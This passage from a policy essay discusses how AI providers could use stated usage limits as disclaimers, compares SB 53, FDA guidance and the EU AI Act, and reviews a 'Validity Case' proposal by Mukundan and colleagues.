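Providers could also use stated boundaries as disclaimers, for example by declaring that a chatbot is not for medical advice while millions of people ask it about their symptoms. SB 53 already requires developers to publish the languages a model supports and its intended uses, but not to show that their tests covered either. The FDA's guidance guards against such disclaimers better because it starts from the people who would otherwise be likely to use the device. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A regulator that adopted the proposal would need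 a rule of this kind and would have to compare the stated boundaries with records of actual use.

Mukundan and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They want limits on use to appear in the interface and in staff procedures, because a restriction found only in technical documents may have little effect. They also call for the Validity Case itself to be tested in trials, which nobody has yet run. These would check, among other things, whether different assessors reach consistent decisions and whether people affected by a wrong decision can get it corrected.
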